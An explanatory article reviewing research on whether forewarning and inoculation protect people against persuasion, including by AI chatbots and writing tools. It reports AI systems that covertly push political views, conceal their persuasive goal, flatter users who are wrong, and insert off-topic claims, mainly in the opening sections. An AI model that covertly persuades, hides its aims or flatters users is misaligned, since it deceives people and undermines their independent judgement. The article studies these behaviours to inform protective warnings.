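# When forewarning protects people from AI persuasion, and why it often fails

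## What is forewarning, and how is its protection measured?

Forewarning means telling people that they are about to face an attempt to influence them, or what that attempt is meant to achieve. Psychologists began testing it with speeches and written messages in the 1960s. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested it with chatbots, AI writing tools and AI systems that flatter their users, with conflicting results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, told some users of a persuasive chatbot what it was trying to make them believe, and the chatbot's effect on their political attitudes fell by about half. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, warned users that a chatbot might take their side even when they were wrong. Those users trusted the chatbot less, but the warning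 had no detectable effect on how much they thought they were in the right.

Suppose a woman asks her usual AI assistant whether she should retrain, because software now does much of her office work. The assistant gives sound advice about courses and costs. Near the end it adds, though she hadn't asked, that a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would let people like her retrain without worrying about the rent. The company behind the assistant has instructed it to speak well of the policy whenever a conversation comes near the subject, and nobody has warned her about this.

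The woman is invented, but researchers have built such an assistant. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had designed. For one group, they instructed it to argue against each person's existing view on basic income when there was a natural opening in the conversation, at most once per relevant session. They also describe a cruder case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

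If the woman had read a notice beforehand, she might have recognized that the remark gave one side of an argument, thought of the cost to taxpayers, and asked for the case against. Psychologists call producing objections to a message while receiving it counterarguing. But she might also have come to distrust everything the assistant told her, including the good advice about courses. Or she might have agreed that AIs can be biased but failed, three weeks later, to apply that thought to a friendly aside about rent.

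### Kinds of notice

The table ranks notices by how much useful information they give the user, with invented wording for the basic income case.

| Information in the notice | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | "You are talking to an AI, not a person." |
| AIs can mislead | "AI assistants make mistakes and can be biased." |
| This AI means to persuade | "This assistant has instructions to change your opinion on a policy." |
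| Which way it will push | "It will try to make you support a universal basic income." |
| Why its arguments are weak | "It will point to trials in which people kept working. Those trials were temporary, and people may act differently when a payment is permanent." |

A notice on the lowest rung is an identity label. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires roughly this much. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots have had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. The label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment described the conversation partner only as "an AI chatbot, not a person".

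Other warnings tell people in general terms that an AI may be wrong or biased. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, gave people making medical decisions explicit figures on how often an AI's recommendations were wrong. People followed fewer of the incorrect recommendations when the figures stressed the risk of error than when they stressed the AI's accuracy. The banner that Ibrahim and colleagues placed above their chat was more specific. It warned users about the chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and validate them whether or not they are right: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Users still had to work out which replies were flattery.

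An intent disclosure goes further and states what the AI is trying to make the user believe or do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and then named the policy the chatbot would argue for. It also quoted the chatbot's instructions, described its method (facts, data and expert opinion) and revealed that it had been instructed not to disclose its goal. Because the card combined two rungs of the ladder with other information, the experiment can't show which part was responsible for any effect.

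Inoculation warns people that their view may come under attack and shows them weakened counterarguments with refutations. The second part, stating and refuting an opposing argument before the real attack arrives, is called refutational preemption. Technique training is a related approach that teaches people to recognise misleading methods, such as selective use of evidence, without refuting any particular claim.

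More specific warnings require more knowledge. Anyone can warn that AIs are sometimes biased, but only someone who knows the assistant's instructions, or has inferred them from its behaviour, can warn that it will favour basic income. Refuting its arguments in advance requires a good guess at what they will be. The user must also still have the information in mind when the assistant makes the remark. Source salience is how clearly a person has the speaker's identity and interests in mind when judging a message. A card that someone read a month ago may provide the knowledge but very little salience.

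### Overt persuasion and covert influence

In overt persuasion, the user knows that the conversation is about a topic and that the other side is arguing a position on it. Influence is covert when its existence, direction or purpose is undisclosed to the user and may go unnoticed. A chatbot can influence users covertly through passing remarks, though in Velez and colleagues' field experiment these moved opinion far less than one overt conversation did. A writing tool can do so through its suggestions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments in which the autocomplete favoured one side of the question participants were writing about.

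The boundary between overt and covert persuasion is not sharp. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants all knew which policy they would discuss and that a campaign promoting it had sent the chatbot, but only those who read the intent disclosure knew that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal. Covert persuasion can also be truthful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them. The remark about rent does not fit neatly into either category, because the woman can inspect the reason but not the motive for offering it.

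Nearly all the evidence on how persuasive AI is comes from overt persuasion. In a 2025 study of 19 models that Simon describes, conversations moved British participants by about 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed research up to May 2025 and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but that result no longer holds for newer models. In June 2026, researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published a comparison with experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

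### What researchers measure

Attitude change, meaning how much a message changes a person's stated view, is the most direct measure of whether a warning protects people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people before and after the chat whether they supported a policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They combined the answers into one score from 0 to 100.

Not all of the shift between the two scores is due to persuasion. People may also change their answers because they have spent ten minutes thinking about the policy, or because they guess what the researchers hope to see. To account for this, Hackenburg and colleagues compared their participants with others who had chatted to an AI about a non-political topic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no such comparison group, since everyone in their experiment talked to the persuasive chatbot. Their design isolates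 the effect of a notice, but it measures less precisely how much of the shift the chatbot caused.

It also matters when protection is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. An experiment that ends with the conversation therefore measures a warning's protection when the AI's effect is largest.

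Many studies also measure trust in the system, but a fall in trust does not necessarily mean that the warning protected people's attitudes, because trust is a judgement about the speaker rather than the topic. The woman may conclude that her assistant is slanted and still find it plausible that a regular payment would make retraining easier. Once she has accepted the argument on its merits, her belief no longer depends on trusting the assistant. The banner also affects the two measures differently. Someone who has spent a whole conversation under a banner about flattery has an obvious answer when a researcher asks how objective the chatbot seemed, but the banner does not help her decide which of her own conclusions to revise.

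Studies also measure awareness of bias, which overlaps with persuasion knowledge, the psychologists' term for a person's understanding that someone is trying to persuade them and by what tactic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured it by asking people how far they agreed that their conversation partner had been trying to influence their opinion, and whether they could tell which strategies it had used. Awareness may rise while attitudes change just as much as before. Attitudes can also change without any awareness. Scientific American reported that users of the biased writing assistant tended not to notice its slant or their own change of mind.

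None of these measures shows whether a warning improved discernment, the ability to reject misleading content while still accepting accurate content. If a warning lowers belief in both false and true claims by 10 points, it has increased distrust without improving discernment. This matters because chatbots often argue for things that are true. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists with people who held a misconception about the economy. A notice that the chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive, so people held on to their misconceptions more. Without help, people seem to discern poorly in such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied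 or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one).

### Reading the numbers

Suppose 1,000 people talk to the same persuasive chatbot, and their support for a policy starts at an average of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Half receive no warning, and their average rises to 62. The other half read a warning first, and theirs rises to 56. The unwarned users moved 12 points and the warned users 6, so the warning's protection was:

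- in absolute terms, 12 − 6 = 6 points;
- in proportion, 6 ÷ 12 = 50 per cent of the movement.

Reporting either figure alone can mislead. A warning that cut a shift from 2 points to 1 would also halve it, but would prevent only 1 point of movement. The percentage is more sensitive to how much of the movement was persuasion. If both groups would have drifted up by 2 points after a chat about gardening, the chatbot's persuasion moved the unwarned group by 10 points and the warned group by 4. The absolute protection is still 6 points, but the proportional protection rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

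Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert a difference into an effect size by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Papers write this as *d*, or as *g* when they add a small correction for sample size, as Hölbling and colleagues do. If the standard deviation is 24 points, the warning's effect size is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 and the chatbot's is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. The warning's effect is small by the usual rule of thumb, which counts 0.2 as small, but it removed half of the chatbot's effect.

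Any such estimate comes from a limited number of people, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is as a result. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true difference. With 500 people in each group, the interval around the 6 points runs from about 3 to 9. It excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant. With 50 people in each group, the interval around the same 6 points would run from about −3 to 15. Because that interval includes zero, the researchers would have to report "no significant effect", even though their best estimate would still be that the warning halved the persuasion.

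Researchers need an equivalence test to show that a warning has practically no effect, because failing to find an effect is not enough. They decide beforehand which differences would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that range. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test of the identity label is a good example. They set the limits at 3.7 points in either direction, an effect size of 0.15. After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the difference between labelled and unlabelled users was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. (Equivalence tests conventionally use a 90 per cent interval.) The limits were rather generous. Unlabelled users moved 12.6 points, and a label that reduced this by 3.5 points would have fallen within the limits, though few people would call that reduction negligible. The interval is more informative than the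 limits, because it leaves room for a protection of about 2 points at most.

Ibrahim and colleagues also chose 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and their non-significant results differ in whether they rule out a benefit that large. The warning about flattery changed people's belief that they were in the right by −0.08, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.19 to 0.03. That interval includes zero but also reductions larger than 0.15, so the warning may have helped a little. A longer warning, which added that such flattery harms relationships and well-being, changed people's willingness to repair their quarrel by −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09, which excludes a benefit of 0.15 or more.

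The warning about flattery lowered one form of trust by 0.18, a statistically significant effect. Its effect on judgement was 0.08, which is not far from 0.18. Ibrahim and colleagues compared each warning with no warning on one measure at a time, so they did not test whether the warning affected trust more than judgement.

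## When does a warning alone make people resist persuasion?

A warning that offers no counterarguments can make people harder to persuade, mainly when the message attacks a view that matters to them and they have time to think before it arrives. The evidence comes from experiments with speeches and written messages, the earliest from around 1960. Allyn and Festinger (1961) told some people in writing which position an expert was about to take, and gave others the same message without the warning. The researchers expected the warned group to be hesitant, suspicious and perhaps a little hostile, and that group was about half a standard deviation less persuaded.

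Other experimenters found no effect, or the opposite one. By 1969 the psychologist William McGuire, who had developed inoculation a few years before, was calling the effects of warnings "frustratingly elusive". In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) explained much of this disagreement by sorting the experiments according to whether researchers had asked people for their opinion between the warning and the message or after the message. This timing reversed the result, though earlier reviewers had thought it made no difference.

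The two sets contain 20 and 17 comparisons. In every comparison, the message argued against what the participants already believed and came no more than 15 minutes after the warning. Wood and Quinn left out inoculation experiments because those also give people arguments. In their figures, a positive *d* means the warned group stood closer to the message's position than the unwarned group, and a negative *d* means it stood further away.

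### Agreeing before the message arrives

After a warning but before the message, people moved, on average, towards the position they were about to hear. The pooled shift was *d* = 0.43, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.28 to 0.58. This is a random-effects estimate, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments.

Wood and Quinn read this as a defence against feeling gullible, an idea they took from McGuire and Millman (1965). Someone who expects an expert to persuade her can save face by moving part of the way toward the expert's position in advance, so that the speech itself seems to change her less. On this account, people should shift most when the message sounds hard to resist, and they did. The shift was 0.71 when the speaker was an expert and −0.04 when the speaker was a peer, though only three experiments used a peer. It was 0.88 when the experimenters said that earlier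 audiences had found the message persuasive, and 0.34 when they only asserted that it was persuasive. When they announced that the message was cancelled, the pooled shift fell to 0.08, which is not statistically different from zero.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed a different explanation in the 1970s. They thought people were retreating to the middle of the scale, where a position is easy to defend and looks broad-minded. Every message opposed the person's own view, so a move to the middle and a move towards the speaker look the same in the data. But people can retreat to the middle without knowing which side the speaker will take, so warnings that named only the topic should have moved them too. Those warnings produced little movement (0.11, from three experiments). People who expected to state their views in front of others also moved less than people who expected to fill in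 a private questionnaire, although a concern for appearances should have made them move more. Cialdini's explanation better fits two experiments in which people expected an immediate discussion, on a subject they cared little about, with someone who disagreed with them. They moved 0.87 towards that person.

The gullibility account is still an inference from the pattern of shifts, because hardly any experimenters measured whether people felt gullible. People may also shift because they take an expert's view, and the expert's success in convincing other audiences, as some evidence that the view is correct. Two experiments by Hass and Mann (1976) partly fit this explanation. When people were told that an expert would deliver a highly persuasive message on a factual question, they shifted towards the message by a large amount, 1.01 and 1.16 in the two experiments. After the message was cancelled,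 they were still 0.49 and 0.57 towards it. The groups were small and the numbers are rough, but about half the shift seems to have remained. However, people who learned of the message without expecting to hear it showed no significant shift, even though they had the same evidence about the expert.

Whatever causes this agreement, it seems to disappear once the message arrives. McGuire and Millman measured some people's attitudes before the message and other people's after it. Before the message, warned people were 0.24 closer to its position than unwarned people, but afterwards the two groups did not differ.

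### Resisting once it has arrived

In the experiments that measured attitudes after the message, warnings generally protected people. The warned group was less persuaded in 14 of the 17 comparisons, and the pooled random-effects estimate was −0.42 (interval −0.63 to −0.22). The clearest exception was Hollander's (1974) experiment on joining the Peace Corps, which had little relevance to the first-year students who took part and in which the warned group was slightly more persuaded.

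An earlier synthesis by Benoit (1998) reached a similar figure from 12 studies: a mean correlation of 0.18 between receiving a warning and resisting the message, which converts to a *d* of about 0.37. Wood and Quinn built on Benoit's set of studies, so the two samples overlap and the agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. Benoit found that warnings worked about equally well under all the conditions he examined, including whether there was a delay before the message. Wood and Quinn had more experiments to compare, and found that warnings had a large effect in some conditions and none in others.

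Resistance here is relative. Seven experiments included people who received neither warning nor message, and compared with them, warned people had usually still moved somewhat towards the speaker. In an experiment by Fukada (1986), the warned group ended up 0.85 standard deviations closer to the message than people who had never met it, and 0.54 short of the people who met it unwarned. The unwarned must therefore have moved about 1.39, and the warning removed roughly 40 per cent of the effect. (The sum is approximate, since the two comparisons use slightly different standard deviations.)

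### Threatened freedom or biased thinking

Psychologists have offered two main explanations of this resistance, and they lead to different advice about warnings.

The first is reactance, a theory Jack Brehm published in 1966. People dislike losing the freedom to hold whatever opinion they choose, and being told that someone intends to change their mind threatens that freedom. They restore it by refusing to be persuaded. Refusing takes no knowledge of the topic and very little thought, so a bare statement of intent should be the strongest kind of warning and should work on busy people too.

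The second explanation is that a warning biases people's thinking. When people expect an attack on their view, they look for reasons to keep it and for flaws in the opposing case. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, include this bias in a general theory of attitude change. How carefully people examine a message depends on their motivation, which a warning or a personal stake can raise, and on their ability, which distraction or ignorance of the subject can lower. Petty and Cacioppo describe one citizen who responds to a tax proposal by going to the library, consulting lawyers and reworking her own tax return, and another who rejects it simply because it is a tax rise. A person's existing attitude can bias even careful thought. On this account, a warning protects people by making them examine the message more as the first citizen does, but with a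 bias towards their existing view. It fails if they lack the time, interest or knowledge.

Comparing types of warning can help separate the explanations. Warnings that stated only an intent to persuade produced resistance of −0.45. Those that gave the topic and position without mentioning intent produced −0.42, and those that gave all three produced −0.39. Under reactance theory, warnings that state the intent should produce clearly more resistance, but they did not. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because people who are told that an expert will argue against their opinion can guess that the expert wants to change it. Fukada also found that people warned of persuasive intent worried more about having their opinions manipulated, as the theory predicts, and Wood and Quinn concede that few other researchers checked for this. The two processes could also work together,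 if irritation motivates people to find objections.

Experiments that varied how much people thought give stronger evidence. Petty and Cacioppo ran two in 1977. In the first, they told college students in writing that an expert was going to argue for comprehensive exams in the final year, a proposal that directly concerned them. They varied how long the students then waited, and had them write down their thoughts before the message began. Warned people in this position tend to counterargue in advance, listing objections to the proposal and points in favour of their own view. The students then received the expert's case and gave their opinion of the exams.

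The warned students finished 0.74 standard deviations further from the expert's position than students who had received neither a warning nor a message, so the expert's arguments had, if anything, backfired. The second experiment gave almost the same figure, −0.75. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the writing, which may explain much of the resistance. Across three experiments in which people listed their thoughts, resistance averaged −0.64, against −0.38 in the ordinary experiments, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

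A delay between the warning and the message increased resistance only for some people. Across the whole collection, experiments with a delay did not show more resistance than those without. But in three experiments that varied the delay directly, a wait of two to ten minutes increased resistance by a further 0.34. These experiments used subjects that affected the participants: limits on teenage driving for high-school students, higher bus and subway fares, and final-year exams. Apparently the extra time helps people who already want to argue, while others spend it thinking about something else.

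### When the topic doesn't touch people

Psychologists call a topic "involving" when it concerns something that will soon affect the person. Six experiments compared warnings on more and less involving topics. In four of them, researchers told college students about a new university policy, such as replacing professors with teaching assistants, and said it would start either soon or years in the future. Only the date differed, so the arguments for and against stayed the same.

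With involving topics, warnings produced resistance of −0.92. With uninvolving ones the figure was −0.01, which amounts to no protection.

Some of that gap comes from two experiments by Chen and colleagues (1992), in which the resistance effects among involved students were −2.31 and −2.70. Effects that large are very rare in psychology, and these came from groups of only 10 and 20 people. The precision-weighted averages of the other four experiments are roughly −0.6 for more involving topics and −0.1 for less involving ones, a smaller gap in the same direction. In one of those four, Dean and colleagues (1971) found more resistance on the less involving topic, but they compared two quite different subjects, annual X-rays for tuberculosis and the election of a disliked politician, so the topics differed in more than involvement.

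Involvement also affected how people's views shifted before the message. In three experiments, people with a stake in the issue moved away from the coming position by 0.31, as if they had already argued themselves into a firmer view. The topics included an immediate rise in tuition fees and, for high-school girls, whether to wait a year after school before marrying.

By this standard, a warning alone is unlikely to protect the woman in the earlier example, whose assistant slips in a remark about basic income. She cares about retraining and may have no opinion on basic income to defend, whereas everyone in these experiments disagreed with the message from the start. The experiments don't show how a bare warning affects people who have no view yet.

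### When people are busy

If warned people resist because they use the time before the message to build a defence, giving them something else to do should leave them unprotected. Three experiments tested this by giving some of the warned participants an unrelated task between the warning and the message. Chen and colleagues ran two of them, and Romero, Agnew and Insko (1996) reported the third in *The Cognitive Mediation Hypothesis Revisited*. The table shows the warning's effect in each case, compared with people who received the message without a warning.

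| Experiment | Warned, no other task | Warned, then given another task |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first | −1.50 | 0.56 |
| Chen and colleagues, second | −1.57 | 0.12 |
| Romero and colleagues, first | −0.69 | 0.06 |

Strong resistance disappeared in all three studies. In Chen's experiments, both groups had several minutes between the warning and the message, so the difference came from how they spent that time. In the pooled results, warned participants who were kept busy were 0.20 closer to the message than people who had received no warning (interval −0.11 to 0.50), so the warning gave them at most a little protection. Romero and colleagues also interfered with people's motivation to counterargue, which reduced their resistance.

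Reactance alone doesn't easily explain these results, because a student who resents being told what to think should still resent it after a few minutes of puzzles.

These results come from small groups, however, with between 20 and 40 busy participants in each experiment. Three related experiments were less consistent. In these, people filled in a questionnaire for a minute or two after the warning and then waited, so the message came after five to ten minutes. On average the warning had almost no effect (0.05), but warned people resisted strongly (−0.76) in Hass and Grady (1975) and leaned towards the message (0.41) in Apsler and Sears (1968). Hass and Grady's message was about a rise in transport fares that would have cost their participants money. A short interruption may do little to weaken resistance when people care about the issue and have free time afterwards.

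People usually open an AI assistant to get something done. The woman reads a notice that the assistant may try to influence her, then starts describing her job and comparing courses. Like Chen's busy students, she has been warned but turns her attention to something else before the persuasion begins. Her situation is probably harder than theirs, because they could at least attend to the message when it came, whereas she is still thinking about tuition fees when the remark about basic income appears. Her preoccupation might also make the remark less persuasive, since she might hardly take it in. The experiments did not test distraction during the message, so they don't show which effect would be stronger. They do suggest that a notice at the start of a session protects users only weakly if it depends on them preparing objections while they work.

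### A popup for targeted advertisements

Most of this research is decades old, and its participants knew a message was coming and waited for it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested the kind of warning a web browser could display. Microtargeting means using personal data to fit a message to the person who will see it. The researchers matched political advertisements to one personality trait, openness to experience, which includes curiosity and a taste for novelty. They took the advertisements from a pool of 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the UK, and used a language model to estimate from the text whether each would appeal to more or less open people.

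Three studies had 666, 432 and 669 participants, all of whom scored either high or low on openness. Each participant rated the persuasiveness of 15 advertisements on a five-point scale. Ten of the advertisements fit the participant's personality, and a popup covered five of those ten until the participant closed it. In the later two studies, the popup told participants that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably the result of microtargeting.

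| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of targeted over non-targeted ads (points) | 0.215 | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| Reduction by the popup (points) | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| Share of the advantage removed | 12% | 22% | 37% |

Targeted advertisements seemed more persuasive in every study. The popup lowered the ratings slightly each time, but the reduction was statistically significant only in the last study, and only barely.

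Carrella and colleagues concluded from equivalence tests that the popup made no practical difference. They treated any effect within 0.126 points in either direction as negligible. Relative to the effect the warning was meant to counter, that range was even wider than the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used for the identity label. In Study 2a, a popup could have removed four fifths of the targeting advantage and still have counted as negligible. In Study 2b, the interval around the popup's effect runs from 0.011 to 0.115 points, or from almost none of the advantage to about two thirds of it. The results are good evidence that the popup left much of the advantage in place, but weaker evidence that it did nothing.

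The design may also hide some of the warning's effect. The same people saw advertisements with and without the popup, and in the later two studies the instructions explained microtargeting and said that the popup would appear on only some of the targeted advertisements. Anyone who became suspicious of all the advertisements would have rated them all lower, and comparing those with and without the popup would not reveal this. The ratings also measured how persuasive an advertisement seemed, with statements such as "Overall, I like this ad", rather than whether anyone's political opinions had changed. Carrella and colleagues cite research in which such ratings predicted later effects, but a person can like an advertisement without adopting its political position.

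Even so, the small effect is roughly what one would expect from the older experiments. The participants could not have overlooked the popup, but it described the advertisement's style and gave them no position to argue against, unlike the notice discussed earlier that named a chatbot's goal and roughly halved its effect. The advertisements had been stripped of their pictures and sponsors' names, and few participants are likely to have had much at stake in them. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some may even have taken the popup as a recommendation, since it implied that they would like the advertisement. Wood and Quinn had proposed that a good warning should urge people to think carefully about the issue, much as Petty and Cacioppo's students had to when they wrote down their thoughts about the exams. The popup instead directed people's thoughts to their own personalities and to how advertisers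 use data, which are little help in judging a political claim.

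## What does refuting arguments in advance add to a warning?

A bare warning leaves people to find their own objections, and they often lack the time, interest or knowledge to do so. Refuting arguments in advance, known as inoculation, supplies some of those objections. It has protected people's views against written attacks for days, whereas the warnings Wood and Quinn reviewed came at most 15 minutes before the message. Nobody seems to have tested inoculation against a chatbot, which can respond to people's objections.

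### Beliefs nobody had questioned

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961. They took the idea from vaccination. Someone raised in a germ-free environment looks healthy but has no defences, and a weakened virus gives the body a chance to build some. McGuire thought beliefs could be vulnerable in a similar way. People avoid arguments against what they believe, so they can be very confident of a view they have never had to defend. When a strong attack comes, they have had no practice in answering it and no earlier reason to prepare.

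To test this, McGuire needed beliefs that hardly anyone had heard attacked, which he called cultural truisms. He found them in health advice. Vinson (1978) reports in *Resistance to Persuasion* that at least three quarters of the students McGuire tested marked 15 on a 15-point scale for statements such as "Mental illness is not contagious" and "It is a good idea to brush your teeth after every meal."

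The students believed they were taking a test of analytical thinking. For some of the truisms they received a refutational defence, which raised and refuted arguments against the belief, and for others a supportive defence, which contained only arguments in favour. Two days later they read a strong attack on the belief and rated how much they still agreed with it.

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) describes messages of this kind from a follow-up experiment. One truism was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The refutational message raised the objections that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors, then answered each in detail. The supportive message explained that check-ups catch illnesses early and reduce epidemics. The attack developed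 two objections at full strength and presented them as findings of modern research.

Vinson gives these average beliefs for the original experiment:

| Treatment | Belief (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 12.62 |
| Attack only | 6.64 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 7.39 |
| Refutational defence, then attack | about 10 |

A single attack lowered undefended students' belief by six points, and the refutational defence prevented more than half of that loss. The supportive defence made no significant difference, even though it had produced the strongest belief of any treatment (14.34) when no attack followed. McGuire called this a "paper tiger" effect. He thought people hardly take in arguments for something nobody doubts, because such arguments seem to belabour the obvious. A treatment that makes people surer of a belief may therefore do little to protect it from later attack.

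### The replication

McGuire and Papageorgis did not report enough statistics to calculate their effect size precisely. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment as a registered report, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Of the 1,331 Dutch students who began, 679 remained in the final analysis. The study used essays of 700 to 800 words on two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is very important to invest in education. One group read refutations of arguments against these beliefs, another read supportive arguments, and a control group read nothing. All the students then rated their beliefs, and rated them again two to seven days later after reading an attack on them.

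| Group | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment (212 people) | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supportive essay (234) | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Inoculation essay (233) | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

Inoculated students lost 0.82 points less than untreated students (interval 0.39 to 1.25) and 1.00 point less than students who had read supportive essays (0.58 to 1.41). The effect sizes are about 0.42 and 0.52. Fransen and colleagues estimate that the advantage over no treatment was about twice as large in 1961.

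By this measure, inoculation removed 37 per cent of the attack's effect, which is probably a slight overestimate. Students first rated their beliefs after reading the essays, and the inoculation essay may already have weakened those beliefs slightly by introducing objections they had never met. In the final ratings alone, inoculated students were 0.60 points above untreated ones, which is 27 per cent of the untreated group's loss. Fransen and colleagues recommend that future studies also measure beliefs before the treatment. They excluded 188 students who scored below 10 on either belief after the treatment. If the inoculation essay lowered some students' scores below 10, the remaining groups were not quite comparable.

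The two topics gave different results. On education, inoculated students lost 1.74 points and untreated students lost 3.04. On antibiotics, the losses were 1.06 and 1.40, and the interval around the difference (−0.21 to 0.88) includes zero. The antibiotics essays were McGuire's own, and Fransen and colleagues suggest that their arguments, which are more than 60 years old, may have become less credible.

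Fransen and colleagues departed from the 1961 study in three main ways. They used two beliefs instead of four and gave each student the same treatment on both, whereas the 1961 students had received different treatments on different beliefs, which could have influenced each other. They had everyone read the refutations, while some of the 1961 students had written their own. They also ran the study online. Beliefs had changed since 1961 too. In a pilot test, none of the original truisms reached the average of 13 that Fransen and colleagues required of a truism.

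Both experiments compared people who received inoculation with people who received supportive arguments and people who received nothing. Neither included a group that received a warning without refutations, so the results don't show what the refutations added to the warning.

### Threat and refutation

Inoculation theory attributes the effect to two parts of the treatment: threat, the recognition that one's view is vulnerable, motivates a person to defend it, and refutational preemption supplies arguments for doing so. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, illustrate the usual format with a message against teenage smoking. It first warns readers that friends will put pressure on their view, then raises an argument the friends might make, such as that smoking isn't really harmful, and answers it. An explicit warning is not essential, because meeting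 an unexpected objection can be threatening enough, and McGuire and Papageorgis relied on this.

If refutations worked only by giving people answers, they would protect only against the arguments they covered. Researchers test this by comparing two kinds of treatment. A refutational-same treatment rebuts the arguments that later appear in the attack, while a refutational-different treatment rebuts other arguments on the same issue.

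In McGuire's follow-up experiment, 168 students completed the experiment in one session. The attack alone lowered belief from 12.44 to 9.94. Students who had just read refutations of the same arguments were almost completely protected, at 12.16, while those who had read refutations of different arguments fell to 9.96, about the same as with no defence. But Vinson describes another experiment in which a week passed between defence and attack. The attack alone lowered belief from 13.23 to 5.73, while students who had read refutations of different arguments fell only to 8.70, and refutations of the same arguments did not protect significantly better.

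McGuire thought the delay explained the contrast, because a person whose confidence has been shaken needs time to find reasons to keep the belief. In the one-session experiment, adding ready-made supportive arguments to the refutations raised belief after an unfamiliar attack to about 11.25, which fits this account. There is little direct evidence, though, that people gather arguments for themselves. In the experiment with the week's delay, inoculated students listed somewhat more arguments of their own, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect on the attack's credibility was clearer. Students who had read refutations of the same arguments rated it at 45 out of 70, against 54 for students with no defence, and refutations of different arguments lowered the rating by a similar amount.

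Banas and Rains (2010) combined 54 cases in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*. Inoculated people resisted attacks better than untreated people by about 0.43 standard deviations, and better than people who had received supportive messages by about 0.22. Refuting the same arguments that appeared in the later attack and refuting different ones did not differ significantly in effect. The meta-analysis excludes McGuire's experiments because he reported too few statistics, so it leaves out his one-session result, which strongly favoured refuting the same arguments.

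The evidence did not support three other predictions. Treatments that created more threat did not produce more resistance. Inoculation did not work best on people moderately involved in the topic. Resistance also did not grow and then fade as the delay before the attack lengthened, a pattern researchers had expected from McGuire's account of people gathering arguments.

These results support inoculation as a method more than they support the theory of why it works. An effect of threat may not have shown up because almost every inoculation message creates some threat, and comparing experiments is a crude way to detect whether more of it would help. But the theory relies on threat most heavily to explain why refuting one argument protects against another, and without good evidence that threat matters, that finding needs a different explanation. The credibility ratings suggest that seeing two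 objections fail may make the whole opposing case look weak, including the parts nobody has refuted.

Inoculation could make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones, because nothing in the procedure depends on the protected belief being true. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to check for tuberculosis. Doctors have since stopped doing this routinely. Students inoculated against objections to the yearly X-ray would have been better able to resist what is now standard medical opinion.

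The advantage of 0.43 is also almost identical to the 0.42 that Wood and Quinn found for warnings without refutations. This doesn't show that refutations add nothing, because the two figures come from different experiments with different topics and delays. The warnings had to last only the few minutes before a speech, whereas the inoculation in Fransen's experiment had to last for days. Refutations should also help more than a warning alone when people are busy. The busy students in Chen's experiments lost their protection when they had no time to think of objections, but someone who has already read an answer only has to remember it. Refutations therefore most plausibly make protection last longer and take less effort, rather than making it stronger at its peak. An experiment could test this directly by giving some people a warning and others a warning with refutations, then varying the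 delay.

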